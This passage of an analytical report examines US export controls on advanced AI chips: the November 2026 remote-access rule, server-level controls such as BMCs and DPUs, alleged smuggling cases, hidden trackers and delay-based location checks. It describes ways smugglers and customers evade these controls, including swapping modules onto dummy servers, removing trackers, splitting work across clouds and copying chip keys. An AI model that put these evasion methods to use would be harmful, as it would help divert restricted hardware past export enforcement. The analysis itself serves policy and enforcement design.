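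Nvidia could penalize a company that refuses by no longer selling to it. For a business that depends on renting out Nvidia's chips, losing that supply would mean a large L in the condition C + pL > G. Honest firms may respond just as well to the prospect of approval. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approved for GPUs, but he worried about another hurdle for customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening.

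Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, but doesn't say out of how many. Nvidia operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its DGX Cloud service alone, so 100,000 would be a modest share of the GPUs in use worldwide. The number also doesn't measure how much of any one customer's fleet is enrolled. Because customers install the agent themselves, a neocloud could enroll 90 servers and leave out ten, and the coverage figure would still rise. Nvidia would have to compare the enrolled GPUs with its sales records, or count the customer's GPUs on a visit, to notice the missing servers.

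### What the remote-access rules ask

A complete list of chips and their locations would give the American government only part of the information it now wants. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which concerns companies that use chips over the internet without importing them.

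BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance and calls the new rule a significant exception to it. Under the old guidance, companies headquartered in China that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent them elsewhere. Demand rose in neighboring countries, where companies built data centers to supply computing power to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

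Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

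The rule measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. For a single chip,

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

The factor of two is there because a multiply-accumulate consists of a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, counting the multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The threshold is 12 million TPP across all the chips to which restricted companies have access. National Law Review works out what this means in hardware:

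| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 GPU | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 GPU | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 |

"Knowledge" of a forbidden use includes being aware that one is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. It has to obtain information about how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not provide this, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use until the supplier resolves the doubt. This gives an honest cloud a strong reason to keep good records, because it can lose the chips if it can't answer.

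The obligation continues after delivery. A foreign data center that later starts providing restricted companies with more than the permitted amount needs authorization for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that companies already above the threshold must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

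BIS has also reinterpreted a 2023 control on exporting chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says that the control always covered such a company remotely using more than half of a data center's computing power, and it wants exporters that read the control more narrowly to report their violations. To show that it complied in the past, a cloud may therefore need customer records from two years before Fleet Intelligence existed. The control can apply even to small data centers. If a restricted company rents 60 of a data center's 100 H100s, it has under a million TPP but more than half the capacity.

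The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit authority over remote access. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed such a law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Nvidia has asked Congress to legislate. If a court decided that BIS lacked the authority, the rule's penalties would no longer apply and L would fall, however good the records were.

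### Why location does not identify the user

Two data centers in Malaysia could each have 800 H100s at the address on its export license. A Malaysian bank might rent all the chips in the first, and a subsidiary of a Chinese technology company all those in the second. Fleet Intelligence could report the same chip model, the same location and much the same utilization for both, even though only the second is over the threshold.

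A location check measures where the accelerator is, usually by timing its responses to signed challenges, but the person sending it work over a network can be anywhere. TecnoAndroid similarly notes of Nvidia's requirement that a company can use chips located abroad without importing any components.

The user's location would not show who owns the customer either, because the subsidiary's engineers might work in Singapore and connect from there. Guidance from BIS (2026) stated in May that BIS looks at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, even if the company itself is somewhere else. The cloud therefore has to ask the customer for ownership documents and check them against company registers. An off-die control can add a signed statement that a particular server was assigned to a particular customer account from one date to another, but someone still has to find out who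 holds the account.

As written, section 744.24 also applies only to exports. A chip installed in Texas has not been exported, so a Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s there falls outside the rule.

### Controlling a customer who cannot touch the server

Once the cloud knows who its customers are, it can use off-die controls to limit what they do. Such controls work best in this setting, because a customer who rents a server never enters the building and so cannot unplug the DPU, swap the network card or move the accelerator to another machine. The control needs no cryptographic binding to the accelerator, because the locked building already stops customers from separating the two. The customer has to attack the control through software, and the cloud employs people to watch for such attacks.

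Suppose a customer rents 16 servers. The cloud configures the DPU in each one to pass traffic only to the other 15, to the customer's own storage, and to one internet gateway. Even if the customer has full control of the host CPU and wipes its operating system, their traffic still has to pass through the DPU, which only the cloud can configure.

The DPU can log the time, destination and amount of data for each connection. It can't read data that the customer has encrypted, but its log can show that a server sent 140 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. To cut the customer off, the cloud changes the DPU's instructions to stop all traffic. The accelerators may continue working on whatever is already in memory, so the cloud can then use the BMC to switch the servers off.

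This is much faster than anything a regulator could do from outside. It meets the condition of detection in time if the cloud notices the violation while the job is running. But the customer may keep part of what they gained. If the cloud stops a 60-day training run on day 40, and the customer downloaded the unfinished model on day 39, they can resume elsewhere having lost about a day's work.

The cloud could make this harder by limiting outgoing traffic. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Downloading it takes under two minutes at 10 gigabits a second and 31 hours at 10 megabits a second. But honest customers also want to download their models, and many would probably switch to a cloud without the limit.

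### When the controls are not isolated

The argument holds only if the customer cannot reach the control through software. With virtual machines, the cloud provider's software sits between the customer and the hardware. On a "bare-metal" server, the customer gets the whole machine and runs software directly on the host CPU. Many customers prefer bare metal for AI work because it gives them full performance.

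A bare-metal server usually has an internal connection between the host CPU and the BMC, so that administrators can manage one from the other. If the cloud leaves this connection open, a customer with administrator rights may be able to change the BMC's settings or firmware. In 2019, the security firm Eclypsium reported that it had rented a bare-metal server from IBM, made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware and returned the server. When it rented the same machine again, the change was still there.

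A malicious customer could have used such a weakness to spy on the next customer. The danger for governance is that a customer might alter the part that reports on them, and the cloud would then unknowingly sign and pass on false readings. Clouds can close the internal connection, accept only signed firmware and reinstall it between customers. Putting the main controls on a DPU also helps, as long as the customer has no administrative access to the DPU either.

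This kind of flaw has a high F and a low c because it probably works on every server of the same model. The cloud has an advantage over a regulator because it can update all its machines within days of learning of the flaw.

### Recognizing a forbidden workload

Some rules depend on what the customer is computing. For example, a cloud might allow a customer to run finished models but not to train new ones. The cloud can try to recognize training from the outside, because training tends to keep many accelerators busy for weeks, makes them exchange results at regular intervals, and periodically saves a large file.

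Even with the 95% accuracy that Ansari reports for classifiers in cooperative clouds, most alarms can be false when violations are rare. Suppose a cloud runs 1,000 jobs in a week and 20 of them are forbidden training runs. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of job, it flags 19 of the 20. It also flags 49 of the 980 permitted jobs, so nearly three quarters of its alarms are false.

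This is less of a problem for a cloud than for an arms inspector, because a cloud can ask the customer what the job is. The lack of tests on customers who disguise their work is a more serious gap. A customer might add pauses, send meaningless data between servers, or mix training with ordinary requests to a finished model. Each of these wastes computing power. If the disguise cuts useful output by 20%, the job takes 25% longer, and a $10 million rental ends up costing $12.5 million. The extra $2.5 million is part of C, and many customers would pay it to get a valuable model.

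The remote-access rule creates an even harder classification problem. According to Holland & Knight, it exempts computing power used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if someone files a report. Companies train recommender systems on accelerators too, so a classifier that only separates training from other work wouldn't help. The cloud provider would need one that can tell a recommender from a language model, even when the customer has an incentive to make them look alike.

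### Splitting the work between clouds

Each cloud sees only its own part of a customer's activity. Suppose a restricted company rents 500 H100s from each of three clouds. Each cloud provides about 7.9 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they provide 23.7 million, almost twice the threshold.

The rule partly addresses this by adding up capacity across "linked data centers". According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), these include separate sites whose digital connections let them work as one, such as by splitting jobs or keeping copies of the same data. That clearly covers one cloud dividing a customer's servers between two buildings. It is less clear whether three competing clouds become "linked" when a customer connects them with its own software. Even if they do, each cloud might not know about the others.

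Some jobs are technically harder to split across clouds than others. Running a finished model for many users is easy to divide, as is testing many small models. Training one large model is harder because the sites have to exchange updates. If they exchange 140 gigabytes after every step over a 10-gigabit connection, each exchange takes 112 seconds, so a five-second step takes about two minutes. But some training methods let each site work for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With one exchange every 500 steps, the sites would compute for about 42 minutes and then exchange updates for under two, a delay of around 4%. These methods may have other drawbacks, such as producing a somewhat worse model. Each cloud's DPU would detect a large file transfer every three quarters of an hour, which could just as well be a backup.

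A regulator could catch the split by collecting customer lists from every cloud and adding up the totals. The company could respond by renting from each cloud through a different subsidiary. The regulator would then have to connect the subsidiaries to their parent, which would again depend more on ownership records than on anything a server can measure.

### Customers who resell access

A customer may also be a cloud provider that rents, say, 1,000 accelerators and divides them among its own customers, and it may not say who they are. The first cloud's DPU detects one tenant with many encrypted connections. Its records about that tenant can be authentic and complete without identifying the people using the machines.

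The new rule covers access through intermediaries as well as by direct customers. Holland & Knight reports that it can also apply when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. To comply, a cloud provider has to know what its customers' customers are doing, but many providers have no right to ask. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not provide the necessary information and advises companies to review them now.

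BIS has relied on this kind of screening before. Its January 2026 rule on licensed chip sales to China required the recipient to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access, so the government depended on the company holding the chips to find out who was using them.

A cloud could require resellers to give every end customer a separate account on the cloud's own system. The DPU could then isolate and log each customer, and the cloud could cut one off without disturbing the rest. This would stop a reseller from hiding how many customers it has or how much each one uses. But the reseller could still enter a false name, and the cloud would then sign accurate records of activity under a fictitious company's name. A regulator that accepted those records as proof would be misled, even though every device had worked as designed.

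Closing an account is also a weak punishment for a shell company, which can be replaced for a few thousand dollars. The cloud could demand several months' rent as a deposit, which would raise L by giving the customer something to lose. But honest start-ups would have to pay the deposit too, and the cloud could keep it only if it discovered who was really behind the account.

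## Do server-level controls follow chips that are smuggled or resold?

A rented server stays in the cloud provider's building with its controls plugged in, but a smuggled server spends weeks in a box, with no power to its BMC or DPU, and then joins a network that the buyer runs. What happens to an off-die control on the way depends on who handles the server and what they want to hide. Criminal cases since 2025 give a fairly detailed picture of the journey, although much of it is still allegation.

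### The route to China

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers that were really for customers in China. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through its site in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say at least $510 million of them went to China within a few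 weeks in spring 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew and put shipments on hold. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

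Greg Lui, who was arrested on 1 October 2026, allegedly used a simpler version of the route. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses Lui, who owns a small firm called Earthmade Computer, of sending servers to China with false paperwork and through third countries. STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) describes one shipment. In January 2024, Lui allegedly forwarded a form in which a Malaysian company acknowledged that it could not pass the servers on to restricted destinations. He then allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, with a packing list that mentioned the restriction on China. In March, an accomplice told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to a buyer in China. The servers contained H100s, according to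 the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

A smuggler's front company can have few assets and no recent business. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s through Hao Global, which a prosecutor described as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025). More than $50 million came in by wire transfer from companies and individuals tied to China. The company had been inactive for ten years before it began buying chips, working out of a vacant office suite (Covering Katy News, *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*). Its shipping papers described the accelerators as adapter cards or ordinary servers, and one consignment went to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Agents stopped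 32 chips in Atlanta, but prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. In a separate case, prosecutors accuse a New York man of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose GPUs Nvidia says it has counted, is the least settled case. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) says the investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has announced no charges. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian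 subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

| Case | What defendants have admitted | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling | Who ultimately used the chips |
| Super Micro | Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls | The roles of Liaw, who pleaded not guilty, and Chang, a fugitive |
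| Earthmade | Nothing | The whole account, including an FBI claim that Lui sold to the Chinese government |
| Megaspeed | Nothing | Whether any diversion took place |

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty. Liaw was due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant.

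### Where the controls have power

A BMC runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is switched off, but it does not run in a shipping crate. The DPU needs the server's main power and a network connection. A seal needs no electricity, but it only works if someone trustworthy inspects it later. The table shows what happens to each kind of device along the route.

| Stage | BMC and DPU | Seal on the server's case | Battery-powered tracker |
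|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at the factory | Running; the maker can record their keys | Intact | Not yet active |
| Freight to the third country | No power | Intact | Reports its position when it has a signal |
| Repacking in a warehouse | No power; easy to take out | Breaks if someone opens the case | Goes out with the packaging, unless it sits deeper inside |
| Freight to China | No power | As the smuggler left it | Works if nobody has found it and the battery lasts |
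| Installation | Running, on the buyer's network | No inspector to check it | Probably found or flat |
| Repair and resale | The repairer may swap them | Breaks | Gone |

The BMC and DPU therefore can't report a diversion while somebody could still intercept the crate. They could report the server's arrival once it is installed, but the buyer can prevent that just by blocking their traffic at a firewall or keeping the server off the internet.

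A verifier could treat missing messages from a server as a warning, as Petrie and Aarne suggest with their regular "all OK" messages. But new servers often send nothing because buyers leave them in boxes while they wait for power, cooling or a building, so the verifier would have to allow a grace period. If that period were 60 days after delivery, the warning would have come too late to stop the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly left for China by mid-May 2025. It would still have come by mid-July at the latest, if the servers had arrived by mid-May. Super Micro's audit took place in August and the Commerce Department's inspection in December. An earlier warning might have stopped the next order, provided it did not go to the salespeople who wanted the sale.

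### Replica servers

Prosecutors say the defendants fooled inspectors by filling Company-1's storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of Super Micro's products. Before the December inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this, but the department does not say whose cameras they were.

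The scale of the diversion is uncertain. In the same announcement, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds" of diverted servers, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of dummies. Earthmade paid about $282,000 per server in the order for 27, and at that price $510 million would buy around 1,800.

Random sampling would not have helped an inspector who only read stickers, because a good replica looks genuine whichever box the inspector opens. If every server in the warehouse is fake, an inspector will discover the fraud by plugging in just one and trying to start it.

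A retrofit could make such a test quicker. The inspector could connect a laptop to the BMC, send it a random number and ask for a signed reply, which an empty metal case can't give. But if nothing binds the BMC to the accelerators, a smuggler who expects the test can move the genuine BMC modules from the real servers to the dummies, and the buyer in China can fit ordinary replacements. The dummies would then return valid signatures, which would be more convincing than the stickers but still misleading. If the spare parts and labor cost $5,000 per server, the swap adds less than 2% to the price Earthmade paid. A DPU with its own keys would have the same weakness, and so would a tracker that the smuggler found and left in the warehouse.

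The inspector would do better to test the accelerators themselves. Each H100 signs with its own keys, so a server that should contain eight of them must produce eight different signatures. The inspector can compare these with the maker's records. A smuggler can pass this test only by leaving the accelerators in the server, which defeats the purpose of smuggling. But the test needs the server's main power and some cooling, and a warehouse may have neither. Inspectors could pick a few servers at random and take them somewhere with both.

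A case in Taiwan suggests a cruder check, which is whether the buyer's site has enough power for the servers. Prosecutors there say that a group bought 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and planned to resell them in China. When Super Micro and Nvidia sent people to inspect the site in September 2025, the buyers allegedly passed off a data center's price quote as a lease and hid that the space could not support 130 servers. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported these details in *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. A B300 server with eight accelerators draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 would need nearly 2 megawatts, which an auditor can check with the electricity company. Forged data in an export permit application eventually exposed the group, after Taiwan's customs service demanded a permit for the last 56 servers. A defendant from the data-center company denies the charges, compares his employer's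 role to a landlord's, and says that customers in the industry commonly move servers. If he is right that moves are common, a control that raised an alarm at every move would often flag honest owners.

### The trackers in the boxes

American authorities have already tried one removable device against smugglers. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people with direct knowledge of the practice, that officials had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to end up in China. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. One 2024 case involved smartphone-sized trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and possibly in the servers. The trackers were meant to detect diversions and help build cases against the people behind them, but they could not stop a server from working.

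They do have two advantages over a BMC. They carry their own power, so they work while the shipment can still be intercepted. They also report to investigators over a connection the smuggler doesn't control.

Smugglers responded by looking for the trackers. Resellers told Reuters that they routinely checked diverted servers for trackers, and one source had seen pictures and videos of people removing them. In a criminal case that August, an affidavit quoted a message from one alleged smuggler telling another to search a batch of servers carefully for a tracker. These people knew about the risk and went ahead, so the trackers had not deterred them and had only made them spend some time on removal.

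The trackers can still be useful, because smugglers have to find every one. Suppose the authorities put trackers in 2% of servers at random and smugglers find 90% of them. A diverted lot of 500 servers would contain ten trackers on average, and with ten, the chance that smugglers miss at least one is about 65%. For a lot of 27 servers, the chance is only about 5%. Smugglers could therefore lower the risk to each consignment by splitting a large lot into many small ones and sending them to different warehouses. Over enough consignments, however, the chance of missing at least one tracker would be about the same as for the large lot.

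The calculation assumes that finding one tracker doesn't change smugglers' chance of finding another. In practice, they learn the usual hiding places and then find nearly all the trackers. The authorities can change the hiding places, but that takes more work per shipment. No public figures show how many trackers have led to a seizure or a conviction, so the 65% only illustrates how a few secret trackers can have a disproportionate effect. Prosecutors also need to protect the method, which makes it awkward to put trackers in every crate.

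### Whole servers and loose modules

A smuggler of whole servers has little reason to remove parts from them. The buyer wants a tested machine that works on arrival, and a missing BMC or network card would lower the price. The control may therefore reach China intact and switched off, and the buyer's technicians then decide what to do with it. In July 2025 the Financial Times found Chinese distributors selling ready-built racks with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips for about half a million dollars per rack. The Super Micro and Earthmade cases also concern complete servers.

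Others deal in the accelerators alone, and then every control on the server stays behind. How easily someone can separate the two depends on the product:

- **Cards.** Some H100s and H200s come as cards for a standard PCIe slot. They fit into an ordinary server from many makers, so a BMC, DPU or root-of-trust chip in the original server has no effect on them.
- **Eight-chip boards.** In most large H100 servers, eight accelerator modules sit on one board that Nvidia supplies to server makers, who build the rest of the machine around it. Rehousing the board in another maker's case is close to normal assembly work. The board has its own management controller, and a control installed there would travel with the chips.
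- **Rack-scale systems.** The NVL72's accelerators depend on the rack's switches and liquid cooling. Breaking a rack up for parts destroys much of its value, so smugglers are more likely to move whole trays or racks. They can still swap the plug-in BMC.

The Hao Global shipments probably belong to the first two groups, since the false papers listed the goods as adapter modules and adapter cards as well as servers. Customs officers would find it harder to notice a case of cards than a pallet of servers that each weigh at least as much as a large person.

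China also has the skills to take accelerators apart. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies there repaired Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export. One firm in Shenzhen said it could repair up to 500 a month, and it had a room with space for 256 servers where it recreated customers' data centers to test the repairs. That same year, the hardware reviewers Gamers Nexus filmed a Chinese workshop moving a gaming card's processor and memory onto a different circuit board. Nobody has shown that workshops do this with H100s on a large scale, and the H100 is harder to rework because its memory shares a package with the die. Still, the designers of a control on the circuit board should not assume that the board and the chip will stay together.

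The repair trade also weakens a claim that Nvidia made after Lui's arrest. Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China* quotes the company calling smuggling "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically". "Technically" presumably refers to the Nvidia support that buyers lose, and independent repairs are a poor substitute for a warranty when a large cluster breaks down every few hours. But the repair market fixes hundreds of accelerators a month, which suggests that many buyers find the chips worth having anyway.

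### How many chips get through?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published by CNAS in 2025, put the number of smuggled AI chips that reached China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips, so the total had to be inferred from scattered evidence, such as press reports of individual deals and of sellers' stocks. Smuggling could therefore be anything from a nuisance for export controls to a serious failure of them.

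The Financial Times instead examined sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people in the trade, and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in spring 2025. That is a minimum based on the deals the newspaper could find. It neither confirms nor contradicts the CNAS figure, because it is in dollars and covers a different year.

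Court cases give a third kind of number, backed by names and invoices but not covering the whole market. The $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent would have bought about 8,900 servers at Earthmade's price, or some 71,000 accelerators at eight per server. The true number is probably lower, because some of the servers held the more expensive B200 and prosecutors have not said that all of them went to China. If the allegations are true, a single buyer could still account for a large part of the CNAS median for one year, which makes the lowest estimates hard to believe. Tom's Hardware also mentions an October 2025 claim, which no court has tested, that Megaspeed helped move around $2 billion worth of chips into China.

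Adding these sums together would be a mistake because the periods overlap, the same servers may appear in both a newspaper's estimate and an indictment, and prosecutors' cases over-represent the smugglers who got caught. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, but this count doesn't help much in estimating p, because p is a share of all smuggling and nobody knows the total.

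### Who stands to lose from being caught?

Suppose a front-company reseller buys the same 27 servers for $7.6 million and sells them in China at a 20% markup. With this invented markup, G is about $1.5 million. Swapping out an unbound control at $5,000 per server costs $135,000, which reduces the profit by 9% and would deter few resellers. The reseller can also leave the swap to the buyer and lower the price by what it costs.

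The rest has to come from pL. If the reseller paid for the servers, a seizure costs $7.6 million, and an 18% chance of one is enough to make the deal unattractive. But Hsu's customers paid in advance, so a seizure would have hurt them more than his company. The reseller's L is then mainly prison. The conspiracy charge against the Super Micro defendants carries up to 20 years, which is a heavy loss for someone living in California but an unlikely one for a director in a country that won't extradite them. The shell company has nothing to lose. A BMC or DPU adds little to p here because it isn't powered on until the goods are out of reach. A tracker, or a customs officer who asks for a permit, can expose the shipment while it can still be seized.

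The American government recently added such a permit in its November 2026 rule on remote access, which requires a license for chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Several of the alleged smuggling routes ran through these countries, and the license gives officials a chance to ask for a lease and an electricity contract before the servers leave. Smugglers could reroute through countries outside the list or find a front company with an American parent.

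Even a modest p should be enough to deter a large server maker, which has far more to lose than Hsu did, including factories, listed shares and a supply of chips that Nvidia could cut off. Super Micro has stressed since its statement *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant, but the case has still had consequences for it. Singapore is investigating the company and complains of limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. A shareholder has also sued its directors and officers, accusing them of enabling the scheme, according to Lotshaw's *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (2026).

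The company's L may not deter the employee who signs a sale, because that person may gain from a huge order and bear only a small part of the loss if it turns out badly. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe a co-founder and a manager who deceived their own compliance staff, and the chief executive says the company was a victim of that deception. An off-die control could help here. If servers have to check in with the compliance department by a certain date after delivery, and the accelerators' own keys sign the message, neither a sales manager nor a friendly auditor can supply the reply. The maker can install this control in its own factory, record every key before shipping, and refuse further orders from a customer whose servers stop checking in. But the control helps only if the maker wants to find diverted servers. Super Micro's compliance team did raise concerns, and $2.5 billion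 in sales still went through.

The end user in China stands to gain the most and risks the least. American courts can't reach a company with no people or property abroad, so L is close to zero and evidence of what the company has done would do little to deter it. A firm with overseas customers or a foreign stock listing is more exposed. Alibaba has denied press reports that it received Super Micro servers, which at least suggests that such a firm cares about the accusation. To deter a buyer without those ties, a control has to raise C or reduce G. An unbound part raises C by the price of its replacement. If the accelerator itself checks for a license that expires after three months, a buyer who expected four years of use would get about a sixteenth of that. The buyer would pay much less for such a chip, which would reduce the smuggler's profit even if no one were caught.

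## Would checking a chip's location deter smugglers and resellers?

American officials have hidden trackers in server shipments, but these located the box or the server, not the chip itself. To enforce an export license, officials need to know where the chip is, perhaps months after someone has thrown the box away. The leading proposal is to send the chip a request over the internet and time its response.

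### How a delay limits a distance

The check relies on landmark servers, which are computers at places the verifier already knows. It has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the accelerator a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. Software on the host CPU passes the number to the accelerator.
3. The accelerator signs the number with its own private key, and the software sends the signature back.
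4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip maker's list of public keys.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel out and back, so for a round trip of t milliseconds

distance ≤ 100t km

A reply after 4 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 400 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds.

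The true distance is usually well below the limit because cables take detours, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 5 milliseconds and the verifier counts that as travel time, the limit grows by 500 km. The verifier can subtract signing time, but only the shortest time the chip could possibly need. Otherwise, an owner who found a way to sign faster could make the chip seem closer than it is. Radio signals in air also travel faster than signals in fiber, covering nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an adversary with a chain of microwave towers could answer within 4 milliseconds from almost 600 km away.

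O'Gara and colleagues describe combining the delays from several landmarks. Each delay limits the chip to a circle on the map, so the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Some methods instead estimate the single most likely position. This is more precise, but an owner can shift the estimate by holding back some replies.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that whoever runs the machine can lengthen the round trip but cannot shorten it below the true travel time. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply may come from a nearby chip, since holding back replies is easy. A verifier has to ask the owner to prove that the chip is close to its approved address, because a slow reply to a Chinese landmark doesn't prove that the chip is outside China.

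This check works well for Malaysia but less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a landmark there could rule out China on its own only if it received a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, including the time taken to sign it. Landmarks further south would help if the circles around them that could contain the chip were small enough too.

### What the check locates

The key used in the location check is on the accelerator die, but the software that relays the verifier's challenge and the chip's signed response runs on the host CPU, where the owner can delete it. Deleting it stops the chip from responding but doesn't let the owner fake its location. A computer in Kuala Lumpur can't sign for a chip in Shenzhen without sending the challenge there and waiting for the signed response.

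If a smuggler took the accelerators out of a server in Malaysia and left the chassis there, a tracker screwed into the chassis would still report that the server was in Malaysia. So would a baseboard management controller (BMC) that signed its replies to location checks with its own key.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares using signal delay to locate a chip with more familiar methods. GPS is far more precise than delay, but its satellite signals may not reach inside a data center, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Methods that use nearby phone masts or wifi routers have also been manipulated, and they typically require adding an antenna. The precision figures below are from the IAPS paper.

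| Method | Precision | What it locates | How a smuggler could beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS tracker in the chassis | 3–100 m | The chassis | Leave the tracker behind, or fake the satellite signal |
| Phone masts or wifi | 50–500 m | The antenna | Leave the antenna behind, or fake the masts |
| Delay, signed by the BMC | 10–1,000 km | The BMC | Leave the BMC behind |
| Delay, signed by the accelerator | 10–1,000 km | The accelerator's key | Stop answering, or copy the key |

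The most serious attack is copying the chip's key. A smuggler who extracted it from the accelerator could load it onto a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would answer the landmark in 2 milliseconds while the chip was used in China. The check would give false assurance, because the signature would be valid and the delay would fit a chip in Malaysia. Every chip has a different key, so a laboratory attack has to be repeated for each one. The greater danger is a firmware flaw that exposes the keys of a whole product line.

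Because an adversary might extract a chip's key, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying chips by small physical differences in their hardware instead. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* proposes a similar approach for rented GPUs that offer no attestation. According to that paper, the approach provides weaker guarantees than a built-in key, and a hostile operator could still enlarge the circles or stop responding.

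### Accuracy, cost and the H100 demonstration

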